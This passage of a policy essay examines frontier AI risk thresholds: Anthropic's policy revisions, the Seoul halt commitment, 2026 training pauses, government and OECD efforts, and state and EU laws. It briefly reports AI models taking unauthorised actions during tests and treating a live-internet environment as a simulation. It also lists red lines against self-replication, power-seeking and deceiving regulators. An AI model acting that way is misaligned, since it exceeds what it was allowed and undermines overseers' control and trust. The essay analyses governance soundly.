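Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, made clear that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic called this a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 had prevented it from pausing. Under the current wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the situations in the appendix. This offers some reassurance but leaves the decision entirely to the company.

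Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its powers over external review, and version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapon.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and appears to still be current, requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from a public risk report. It also requires that at least 200 employees see the complete text, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. Anthropic explained that some of the material was too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company.

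The most important change in version 3.4 narrows the threshold for automating AI research. If progress would have slowed to half its normal pace without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal, Anthropic would not count that as the "dramatic acceleration" that triggers the threshold, because the trend might simply continue. It would still consider the threshold reached if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. This is a reasonable way to define runaway progress, but it also makes the two promises to delay less likely to apply. Those promises cover only "highly capable" models, and a model counts as highly capable only once it crosses this threshold.

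### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

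In its February announcement, Anthropic also explained why the old policy had not worked as intended. The company had expected that once a model crossed a threshold, other companies and governments would be persuaded to act. Instead, the evidence about whether models had crossed one was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

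Anthropic had already handled ambiguity with Claude Opus 4 by applying the stricter safeguards anyway, so ambiguity alone is a weak reason to drop a pause. The problem was that "we can't rule it out" is a poor argument for asking competitors to accept expensive restrictions, especially when, as Anthropic complained, politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

The higher safety levels also looked impossible for one company to meet alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report whose highest security level is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. The report describes that level as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made its own higher levels easy to meet, but thought that would go against the policy's purpose. It preferred to change the policy openly before reaching those levels.

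GovAI reports another justification. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Removing this automatic penalty might therefore produce more honest reports.

### The case against the change

The main objection is that a promise to stop is useful only when stopping would hurt the company. If a company keeps the promise while doing so is easy and withdraws it when it might soon have to stop, the promise never constrained it. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts the argument about competitors that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had made to Time. But it objects that Anthropic replaced the only provision that could have prevented a release with a requirement to document it.

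GovAI's first reaction was also rather negative, mainly because dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause invites public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, but publishing a report that admits to high risk and explains why the company is going ahead probably won't provoke the same reaction. A pause would also have credibly signaled that the company thought the danger was serious, which might have led governments to solve the problem Anthropic describes. Anthropic seems to give this effect too little weight in its argument about stopping alone, though nobody knows how large the effect would be.

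GovAI raises several other concerns:

- People who believed that the pause was binding may trust Anthropic's new promises less.
- Other companies may cite the change to weaken their own policies without adding new reports or goals.
- If only regulation can solve the problem of competition, Anthropic should be lobbying for it harder.
- The company still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports.

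GovAI became more positive after closer study. It saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. It preferred the last because it thought being honest about constraints was better than maintaining a promise the company wouldn't follow. GovAI had never thought a pause likely, and Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The risk reports were also an advance, since no other leading developer explained its decision to proceed in such a structured way or covered internal models.

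GovAI is right that a promise nobody expects the company to keep provides false comfort. It argues less convincingly against using the exception, saying that Anthropic would have been tempted to claim that its model added little risk even when that was untrue. The same temptation exists under version 3.0, because the company can still justify a release partly by comparing itself with competitors, although it needs more signatures to do so. Anthropic could instead have kept the pause as the default and required the board to approve and announce each exception. As GovAI observes, the company used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if competitors were careless, but it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors are careful or far behind. This means that when the facts about competitors are unclear, the company now continues by default instead of acting cautiously.

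### Whether the change breaches the Seoul commitments

The companies that signed in Seoul may change their approaches as the science develops if they publish the changes and their reasons. Anthropic published both at length, but it is unclear whether publication is enough when the change removes a promise to halt.

The case for Anthropic starts with the breadth of that permission, which covers the approaches "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII". These include clause IV, with no exception for the halt. The halt clause is also narrow, since it applies "in the extreme" and only if mitigations "cannot" keep the risk below the threshold. Anthropic has never said it would release a model in those circumstances, and it says it would strongly consider pausing. Finally, each company chooses its own threshold and baseline. Anthropic could set its threshold as a limit on the risk its model adds to a world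 with competitors' models in it, and then comply with clause IV while continuing alongside careless rivals.

The case against Anthropic relies on other words in the same text. A company's approach to meeting certain outcomes may evolve, and the first of those outcomes is to manage risks effectively. Replacing a bad test with a better one changes the approach, but giving up the promise to stop arguably gives up the outcome. Companies also "commit" to the halt, which would mean little if they could drop it by publishing an explanation. The permission to change also refers to the evolving state of the science, and only one of Anthropic's reasons, the ambiguity of its tests, is clearly about science. Anthropic also cited competition and the political climate, but clause IV contains no exception for either.

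Clause II requires each company to set its own limits on intolerable risk. Anthropic could avoid clause IV by arguing that the thresholds in version 3.0 are recommendations for the industry rather than limits of this kind, but it would then have a problem with clause II. Relying on a threshold based on added risk has a similar weakness, because Anthropic hasn't published one.

The reading against Anthropic is more convincing when applied to its written policy. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to proceed above its thresholds if it judges that the benefits justify the risk, which Clause IV does not allow even if Anthropic publishes its reasons. However, Anthropic would break the promise to halt only by developing or deploying a model whose risk it could not bring below a threshold, and there is no public evidence that it has done so.

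OpenAI's exception for rivals is easier to defend because the company may use it only if the overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase. But it too could allow a release that OpenAI's ordinary safeguards would have blocked. The Seoul text has no such exception, and no outside body can settle either case.

### Halts and delays in 2026

The last sentence of clause IV requires a company to abandon a model if mitigation fails, and no company has publicly reported doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported delays, and the table lists the main ones.

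| Announced in 2026 | What the company held back | Reason it gave | Tied to a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August, OpenAI | Work on its model Astra that did not meet new security rules | Astra might have "critical" ability in cyberattacks | Yes |
| 18 August, OpenAI | Two weeks of some training; its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face break-in and the findings on Astra | Partly |
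| 1 September, Anthropic | Several weeks of some training; some cybersecurity tests | Its models had taken unauthorised actions during tests | No |
| 30 November, Anthropic | General release of new models; full internal use of one; training of the next | Its safeguards and security needed to improve | No threshold cited |

OpenAI's Astra model is the best example of a threshold slowing a company down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. This matches the part of clause IV under which a company waits while it improves its mitigations. Some work on the model continued, so the halt was not complete.

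OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of projects were still paused on 18 August. It estimated that the company's new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. The two-week pause affected reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The company also said its approach would have to extend beyond its existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds. The rewrite may make the rules stricter, but critics of Anthropic's change would see a similarity in the timing.

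Anthropic's pauses do not seem to have followed from a threshold. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks to install live monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which its models run. Most of the training had resumed by September. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, in one of the incidents, a model continued to treat its environment as a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. GovAI's analysis of version 3.0 had noted that the rewrite removed the references to cyber operations, which had been under assessment but were never a formal category.

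News reports describe the November announcement differently, probably because it combined several measures. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were not good enough. The company had also delayed full internal use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company pushed back training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the decision proactive rather than a response to an incident, and said the delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

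These delays show that Anthropic was willing to stop without a promise that forced it to. They are also in tension with its argument that stopping alone has limited value. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he also argues that a company can lead its competitors towards safer practices by example. A six-week delay may be short enough for a company to set an example without falling far behind. Investors weren't alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened.

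Almost all the evidence for these delays comes from the companies. METR agreed to review the incidents at Anthropic, but no outsider has published a check on how much training either company stopped, or for how long. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan in September that the slowdowns were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic's November delay was no more predictable, because the company would decide for itself in January whether it had made enough progress.

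## 2024 to 2026: governments' attempts to set thresholds themselves

On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies announced their pledge, 27 countries and the EU issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They promised to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit of February 2025. As of December 2026, governments have not agreed on any such threshold, and the 27 countries do not appear to have published a joint proposal for one.

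### Severe risk and intolerable risk

The ministers gave two examples of severe risk. One is a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to develop, make, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that could evade human oversight, for instance by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself without permission. The examples do not include cyberattacks, for which many developers now have thresholds.

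The governments wanted to find the point at which a model would be very dangerous if nobody did anything to reduce the risk. A company that sets a threshold for intolerable risk is instead deciding how much danger it will accept once its safeguards are in place.

Suppose governments had agreed that an increase of 0.04 percentage points in the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is severe. The invented model from the first section adds 0.05 points without mitigations, so everyone would know that it needed safeguards. But its developer would still choose its own limit. If the developer chose 0.02 points, it would have to remove at least 60% of the increase before release. Another developer might accept 0.035 points and release the same model after removing only 40%, and both limits would be consistent with the governments' threshold.

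An agreed threshold would still have helped, because the companies' text does not define "severe" and each developer decides for itself which risks count. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said in the UK government's announcement that companies would set thresholds beyond which they wouldn't release a model, and countries would work together to determine where risks become severe.

The ministers planned to collaborate, with the "ambition" of developing proposals "for consideration". They also recognised that each government had a role in setting rules for its own jurisdiction, so a country could regulate without waiting for the others. The announcement made the governments' promise sound firmer than it was, describing countries as agreeing to develop "shared risk thresholds". Computer Weekly ran the story under a headline about setting red lines, although its article noted that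 the statement lacked specificity.

China took part in the talks in person, including that day's discussion of safety, but did not sign on to the joint effort to define severe risk. The day before, Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer, had signed the companies' pledge to set limits on such risk.

### What the OECD's experts wanted

The main follow-up was a study by the OECD with researchers from Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. It began in July 2024 with the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Its questions included how governments or companies could measure real systems against a threshold and what they should require of a system that exceeds one. Only 45 people replied. A survey of experts followed in September and October, and 166 of the 379 invited took part.

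Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, report the results of both. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). About 127 of them answered the questions on who should set thresholds:

| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
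| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

Of the 98 statements, the experts least liked the one saying that companies alone should set thresholds. The Seoul companies had agreed to something close to this four months earlier, although they had also promised to take input from trusted outsiders. The experts' second-least favourite statement was that companies should set thresholds until governments are ready. Many defenders of the Seoul pledge had justified it in roughly this way.

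The experts were much happier with the pledge's content. On average they agreed (0.83) that a company should pause development and deployment if a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company can't implement adequate mitigations, which is more or less the halt clause. They were neutral (0.00) on a strict rule against releasing any model whose estimated risk is over a limit, mainly because risk estimates are so unreliable. They agreed most strongly (1.56) that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. To check whether a model has exceeded one, they preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies (0.79).

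The experts agreed far less on how to choose the level. Three methods got modest support: asking experts (0.63), borrowing from other dangerous industries (0.61) and weighing costs against benefits (0.59). The experts were neutral on inferring acceptable risk from the risks people already take in everyday activities such as driving. None of the 98 statements proposed a particular limit, so even unanimous agreement would not have given ministers a threshold to adopt.

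The survey has other limits. Its respondents came from the OECD's own network and from leading research institutions, and 61% of those who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain or France. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they accept that their questions may have implied this. Private-sector respondents, about a fifth of the total, were less keen on outside involvement. When asked whether a company should notify an independent public body if a model exceeds a capability threshold, they averaged 0.5, against 1.33 for everyone else.

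The OECD published the full results in August 2025, six months after the summit for which ministers had wanted proposals.

### Paris, New Delhi and after

Thresholds were the subject of a side event in Paris on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) gives the programme of the two-hour session. The OECD and the British government's AI Safety Institute invited people from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear and aviation fields, and explicitly linked the session to the ministers' promise in Seoul.

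According to a summary on the OECD's website, participants in the discussion pointed out that frontier AI is new, changes constantly and has many uses, so nobody has the kind of accident records that support aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that AI is too new for limits, but it doesn't help anyone calculate them. Participants also struggled to translate between limits on risk and limits on capability, and warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgment behind it. The organisers finished with a list of open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

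The leaders arrived three days later and mostly discussed other subjects. The AI Action Summit (2025) ended with a statement on access to AI, energy use, jobs and sustainable development. It praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes "the voluntary commitments launched there", but doesn't mention thresholds, severe risks or the proposals due by then. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed it, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not, even though Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit and its institute had just co-organised the session on thresholds.

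The AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi in February, attracted still more support, this time including the United States, Britain and China. Its declaration's one short passage on secure and trusted AI recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies that enable innovation. The declaration too has nothing on thresholds or severe risk. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) says that the declaration is nonbinding and that the week produced more investment than binding commitments. The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026) also reports New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, the first of which concerns evidence about how people use AI.

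The number of signatories rose from Seoul to Paris to New Delhi, while the language on severe risk disappeared. Governments may have reached wider agreement only by leaving out this difficult subject. But the French and Indian hosts also had different priorities from the British, and the final texts don't show whether anyone tried to include thresholds.

Governments returned to the subject in autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. These measures would go far beyond New Delhi. But the 2023 White House pledge was weak because it included testing but set no limit, and compulsory tests would have the same weakness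 unless somebody also decided which results are unacceptable.

Two other texts from that autumn again relied on companies. Euronews's *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes an accord that its signatories regarded as "morally binding". Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed French President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacked enforcement power. A shutdown mechanism is worth having, but it provides a way to stop a model without specifying when to do so. Mistral's signature is also a little awkward, since METR's December 2025 index listed it among the companies that had not published the safety framework they promised in Seoul.

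The prospects for a global threshold don't look good, partly because the US and China are moving further apart (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, July 2026). Rebecca Finlay was more hopeful. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), she argued that the roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists.

### Red lines and thresholds from researchers

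Researchers have been readier than ministers to put limits in writing. Western and Chinese scientists agreed on a set of red lines in March 2024, two months before Seoul, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Schuett and colleagues summarise them. The lines rule out any AI that can:

- replicate or upgrade itself unless people have expressly agreed and helped
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
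- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines

Schuett and colleagues use "red line" to mean a capability that is unacceptable whatever the mitigations. That is much stricter than the Seoul pledge, under which good enough safeguards can make almost any model acceptable. OpenAI, for example, added safeguards to Astra and released it even though the model had reached the company's critical level for cyberattacks. Under the scientists' red line on cyberattacks, OpenAI probably could not have released it at all. The experts in the OECD survey liked the idea of red lines, and they supported a pause when a model crosses a red line (1.27) more strongly than a pause when it crosses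 a capability threshold. But the list of red lines, like the companies' frameworks, uses vague terms, and nobody has said how much counts as "substantially" or "unduly".

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley, is the fullest attempt to help governments and companies write thresholds. The center's researchers reviewed existing policies and risk classifications, published a draft after a roundtable in November 2024, and revised it after a December workshop with people from companies, universities, government and civil society.

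The draft dealt with dangerous capabilities that people might misuse. The final version also includes harms that build up slowly across society, and its definition of intolerable risks extends to inequality and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". It covers eight categories: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human oversight, manipulation, deception, toxic content, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. The researchers argue that a narrow focus on future catastrophes would let companies avoid responsibility for damage their models may already be doing.

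The wider definition would make the governments' task harder, though the worry behind it is fair. Ministers from almost any country can agree that a model should not help terrorists make a pathogen, but they would not agree on which changes to social values are unwelcome. There is also no single event that makes discrimination intolerable, so a threshold for it would have to count many small harms over time.

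The advice on how to set a threshold is more useful, and some of it would close gaps in the Seoul text:

- Leave a margin of safety for errors in estimating the risk and the effect of mitigations.
- Compare the model with an appropriate base case when judging whether an increase in risk is minimal or substantial.
- Test how capabilities interact with each other, and how models interact, as well as testing each capability alone.
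- Map how likely each outcome is against how severe it would be, and use that to decide which combinations are intolerable.
- Involve several kinds of stakeholder in the decision.

In the earlier example, the developer would have to wait if the margin of safety were large enough to cover its pessimistic estimate. Its best guess for the remaining risk was just under its limit of 0.02 percentage points, but its pessimistic estimate was 0.03.

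The Berkeley researchers recommend thresholds for some outcomes and work through three cases: biological and similar weapons, models that deceive the people testing them, and misinformation. They want thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and that err on the side of safety when data are scarce. However, they deliberately do not draw explicit red lines, and they give no standard scale of severity or definitive probabilities. A government could use their work as a template but would still have to choose the limit.

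### Why a number is still hard to defend

A government that wanted a numerical limit would also need a way to tell whether a model exceeds it. Several of the same researchers held a workshop on this problem with 22 experts and published the results in September 2026 as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The paper found no consensus on the best method, and the difficulties it lists explain much of why the ministers' proposals never appeared.

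One difficulty is that a risk model usually gives only a lower bound on the total risk. It sets out the steps from a dangerous capability to harm, with a probability for each, but no team can trace every route. A lower bound is good enough for deciding which safeguard to improve first, but showing that an AI is within a safety limit requires an upper bound. Suppose a developer models three routes to an attack and finds that its AI adds 0.005 percentage points to the probability of an attack through each. The total is 0.015, under the developer's limit of 0.02. If the developer has missed two more routes of the same size, the true figure is 0.025 and the AI is over the limit.

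The steps also depend on one another. A risk model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten quantities has 45. Most risk models treat the quantities as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. The error can be large. If an attack needs three steps and an attacker has a 50% chance at each, the overall chance is 12.5% when the steps are independent, but 50% if an attacker who manages one step always manages the others.

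The most awkward problem is checking a risk model's estimates. Insurers can test a flood model against records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. The workshop suggested testing parts of a model instead. For example, researchers could give novice hackers unrestricted access to an AI, measure how much better they do, and compare the result with the risk model's estimate. They could also run several risk models built on different assumptions, as climate scientists do. The results would still be useful if the estimates of total damage differed but the same safeguard helped most in every model.

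This supports Koessler and colleagues' approach of using a rough limit on risk to help set capability thresholds, but it doesn't help much in drawing a sharp line between 0.02 and 0.03. A government could follow their approach today if it accepted that critics could attack every number behind it.

### Whether regulators should choose the limit

Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, because setting a threshold involves value judgments that science alone can't settle. Someone has to weigh a model's benefits against its possible harms, and decide how much the cost of safeguards should count and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. Other industries make such choices openly. The American nuclear regulator consulted the public about its safety goals in the 1980s. American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits near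 schools, hospitals and prisons, which reflects a view about whom society should protect most.

A company has no obvious right to make those choices for everyone else, and it has a strong reason to make them in its own favour. Experts in the OECD survey agreed almost unanimously that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. The average score for this was 1.54, the second highest of all 98 statements.

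The usual reply is that developers know far more than regulators. They have seen what their unreleased models can do, employ many of the people who study AI safety, and can build and test new safeguards. Schuett and colleagues make a similar point about mitigations, and some of their respondents doubted that the public, including the people most at risk, knew enough to contribute much.

This reply is strong on estimating a model's risk and choosing safeguards, for which knowledge of the model is essential. It is weak on the question that matters here, because that knowledge doesn't settle how many deaths are acceptable in exchange for a better coding assistant. British nuclear operators know their plants better than the regulator does, and they do the calculations, but they don't choose the level at which a risk to the public becomes unacceptable.

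The reply is stronger against capability thresholds. A regulator that wants to limit how much laboratory help a model may give has to know what current models can do and which tests can detect it. Without access to unreleased models, it will write a threshold that is too vague to apply or that the next model makes obsolete. This is a serious problem for any government that wants to write its own thresholds, because capability thresholds are the kind that testers can check.

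A government could, however, set the limit on risk and leave developers to propose capability thresholds that they expect to keep their models under it, with somebody independent checking the reasoning. Experts in the OECD survey were neutral about a similar arrangement, in which governments set the outer bounds and companies set individual thresholds. They may have objected to leaving out everyone else, since they much preferred panels with a wider membership.

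Some participants in the workshop on risk modelling wanted a similar division of the technical work, with developers producing the basic risk models and outside evaluators challenging them with independent information. Jackson and colleagues add that an organisation should not advise a developer and later audit the same work. They also want legal protection for anyone who discloses a danger in good faith before there is a fix, since a company that expects a lawsuit will keep quiet. NASA runs an aviation reporting system that began because companies hesitated to share data directly with their regulator, and workshop participants thought AI could use something like it.

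Many governments also have a stake in the limit because they want their own AI companies to win. A limit set by one developer's home government would also affect people in countries that had no say in it. Workshop participants liked the idea of an international body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but noted that governments with an interest in low estimates had pressured that panel too. Regulators still have the better claim to choose the limit because voters and courts can hold them to account, but that claim is weaker when the risk crosses borders and the regulator depends on the company for its evidence.

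### Who sets the threshold in law, and who can stop a model

Since 2025, several laws have turned parts of the Seoul pledge into legal duties. Most of these laws require large developers to have thresholds but let the developers choose them.

The European Union has gone furthest. In its AI Act, lawmakers set a limit themselves by banning some uses of AI outright as an "unacceptable risk", but the bans cover applications and do not limit how dangerous a frontier model may be. For the most advanced general-purpose models, the main document is a code of practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories define their own criteria for acceptable risk, including tiers based on what a model can do, and may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. These terms are very close to the companies' text from Seoul. The code also asks for "state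 of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, which Jackson and colleagues criticise.

Under the AI Act, the developer still sets the threshold, but for the first time the European Commission can overrule a bad decision. It can evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce the risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. These powers took effect in August 2026.

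California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law sets the minimum severity of a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI now uses the same figures. But the law doesn't limit how likely such an event may be, so a developer still decides whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is acceptable. The state can seek fines from a company that breaks the rules, but the law gives it no power to veto a release.

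New York came closer to a prohibition. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. That phrase is about as vague as the Hiroshima code's "substantial risks", but the state attorney general would have enforced it. The governor then negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and made the law much more like California's. From January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

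Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company follows its own framework, which outsiders have mostly been unable to do. But a company whose framework sets a lenient threshold can pass the audit by keeping to it.

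| Law or code | Who sets the threshold for acceptable risk | Can a government block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer | Yes; the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California, SB 53 | The developer; the law defines only the severity of a catastrophe | No; the state can seek fines |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The developer | No general veto; the state can seek fines |
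| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer, with outside audits from 2028 | Apparently no general veto |
| Draft federal bill, October 2026 | A court would judge whether a catastrophic risk is imminent | Only if the government convinces the court |

The last row is a proposed bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress and that Politico published in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

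The draft would give the American government a power that none of the three state laws contains. A court is also independent of both the developer and the officials who might want to help or punish it. But releasing the invented model without safeguards would raise the chance of a catastrophic attack by only 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000, each year. Many people would find that risk intolerable, and it is two and a half times the developer's own limit, but it would be hard to persuade a judge that the catastrophe was "imminent".

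Under Anthropic's draft, officials trying to stop a company would also have to prove that its model is dangerous, and the company would hold much of the evidence they needed. A British nuclear operator, by contrast, has to satisfy the regulator that its plant is safe enough to run.
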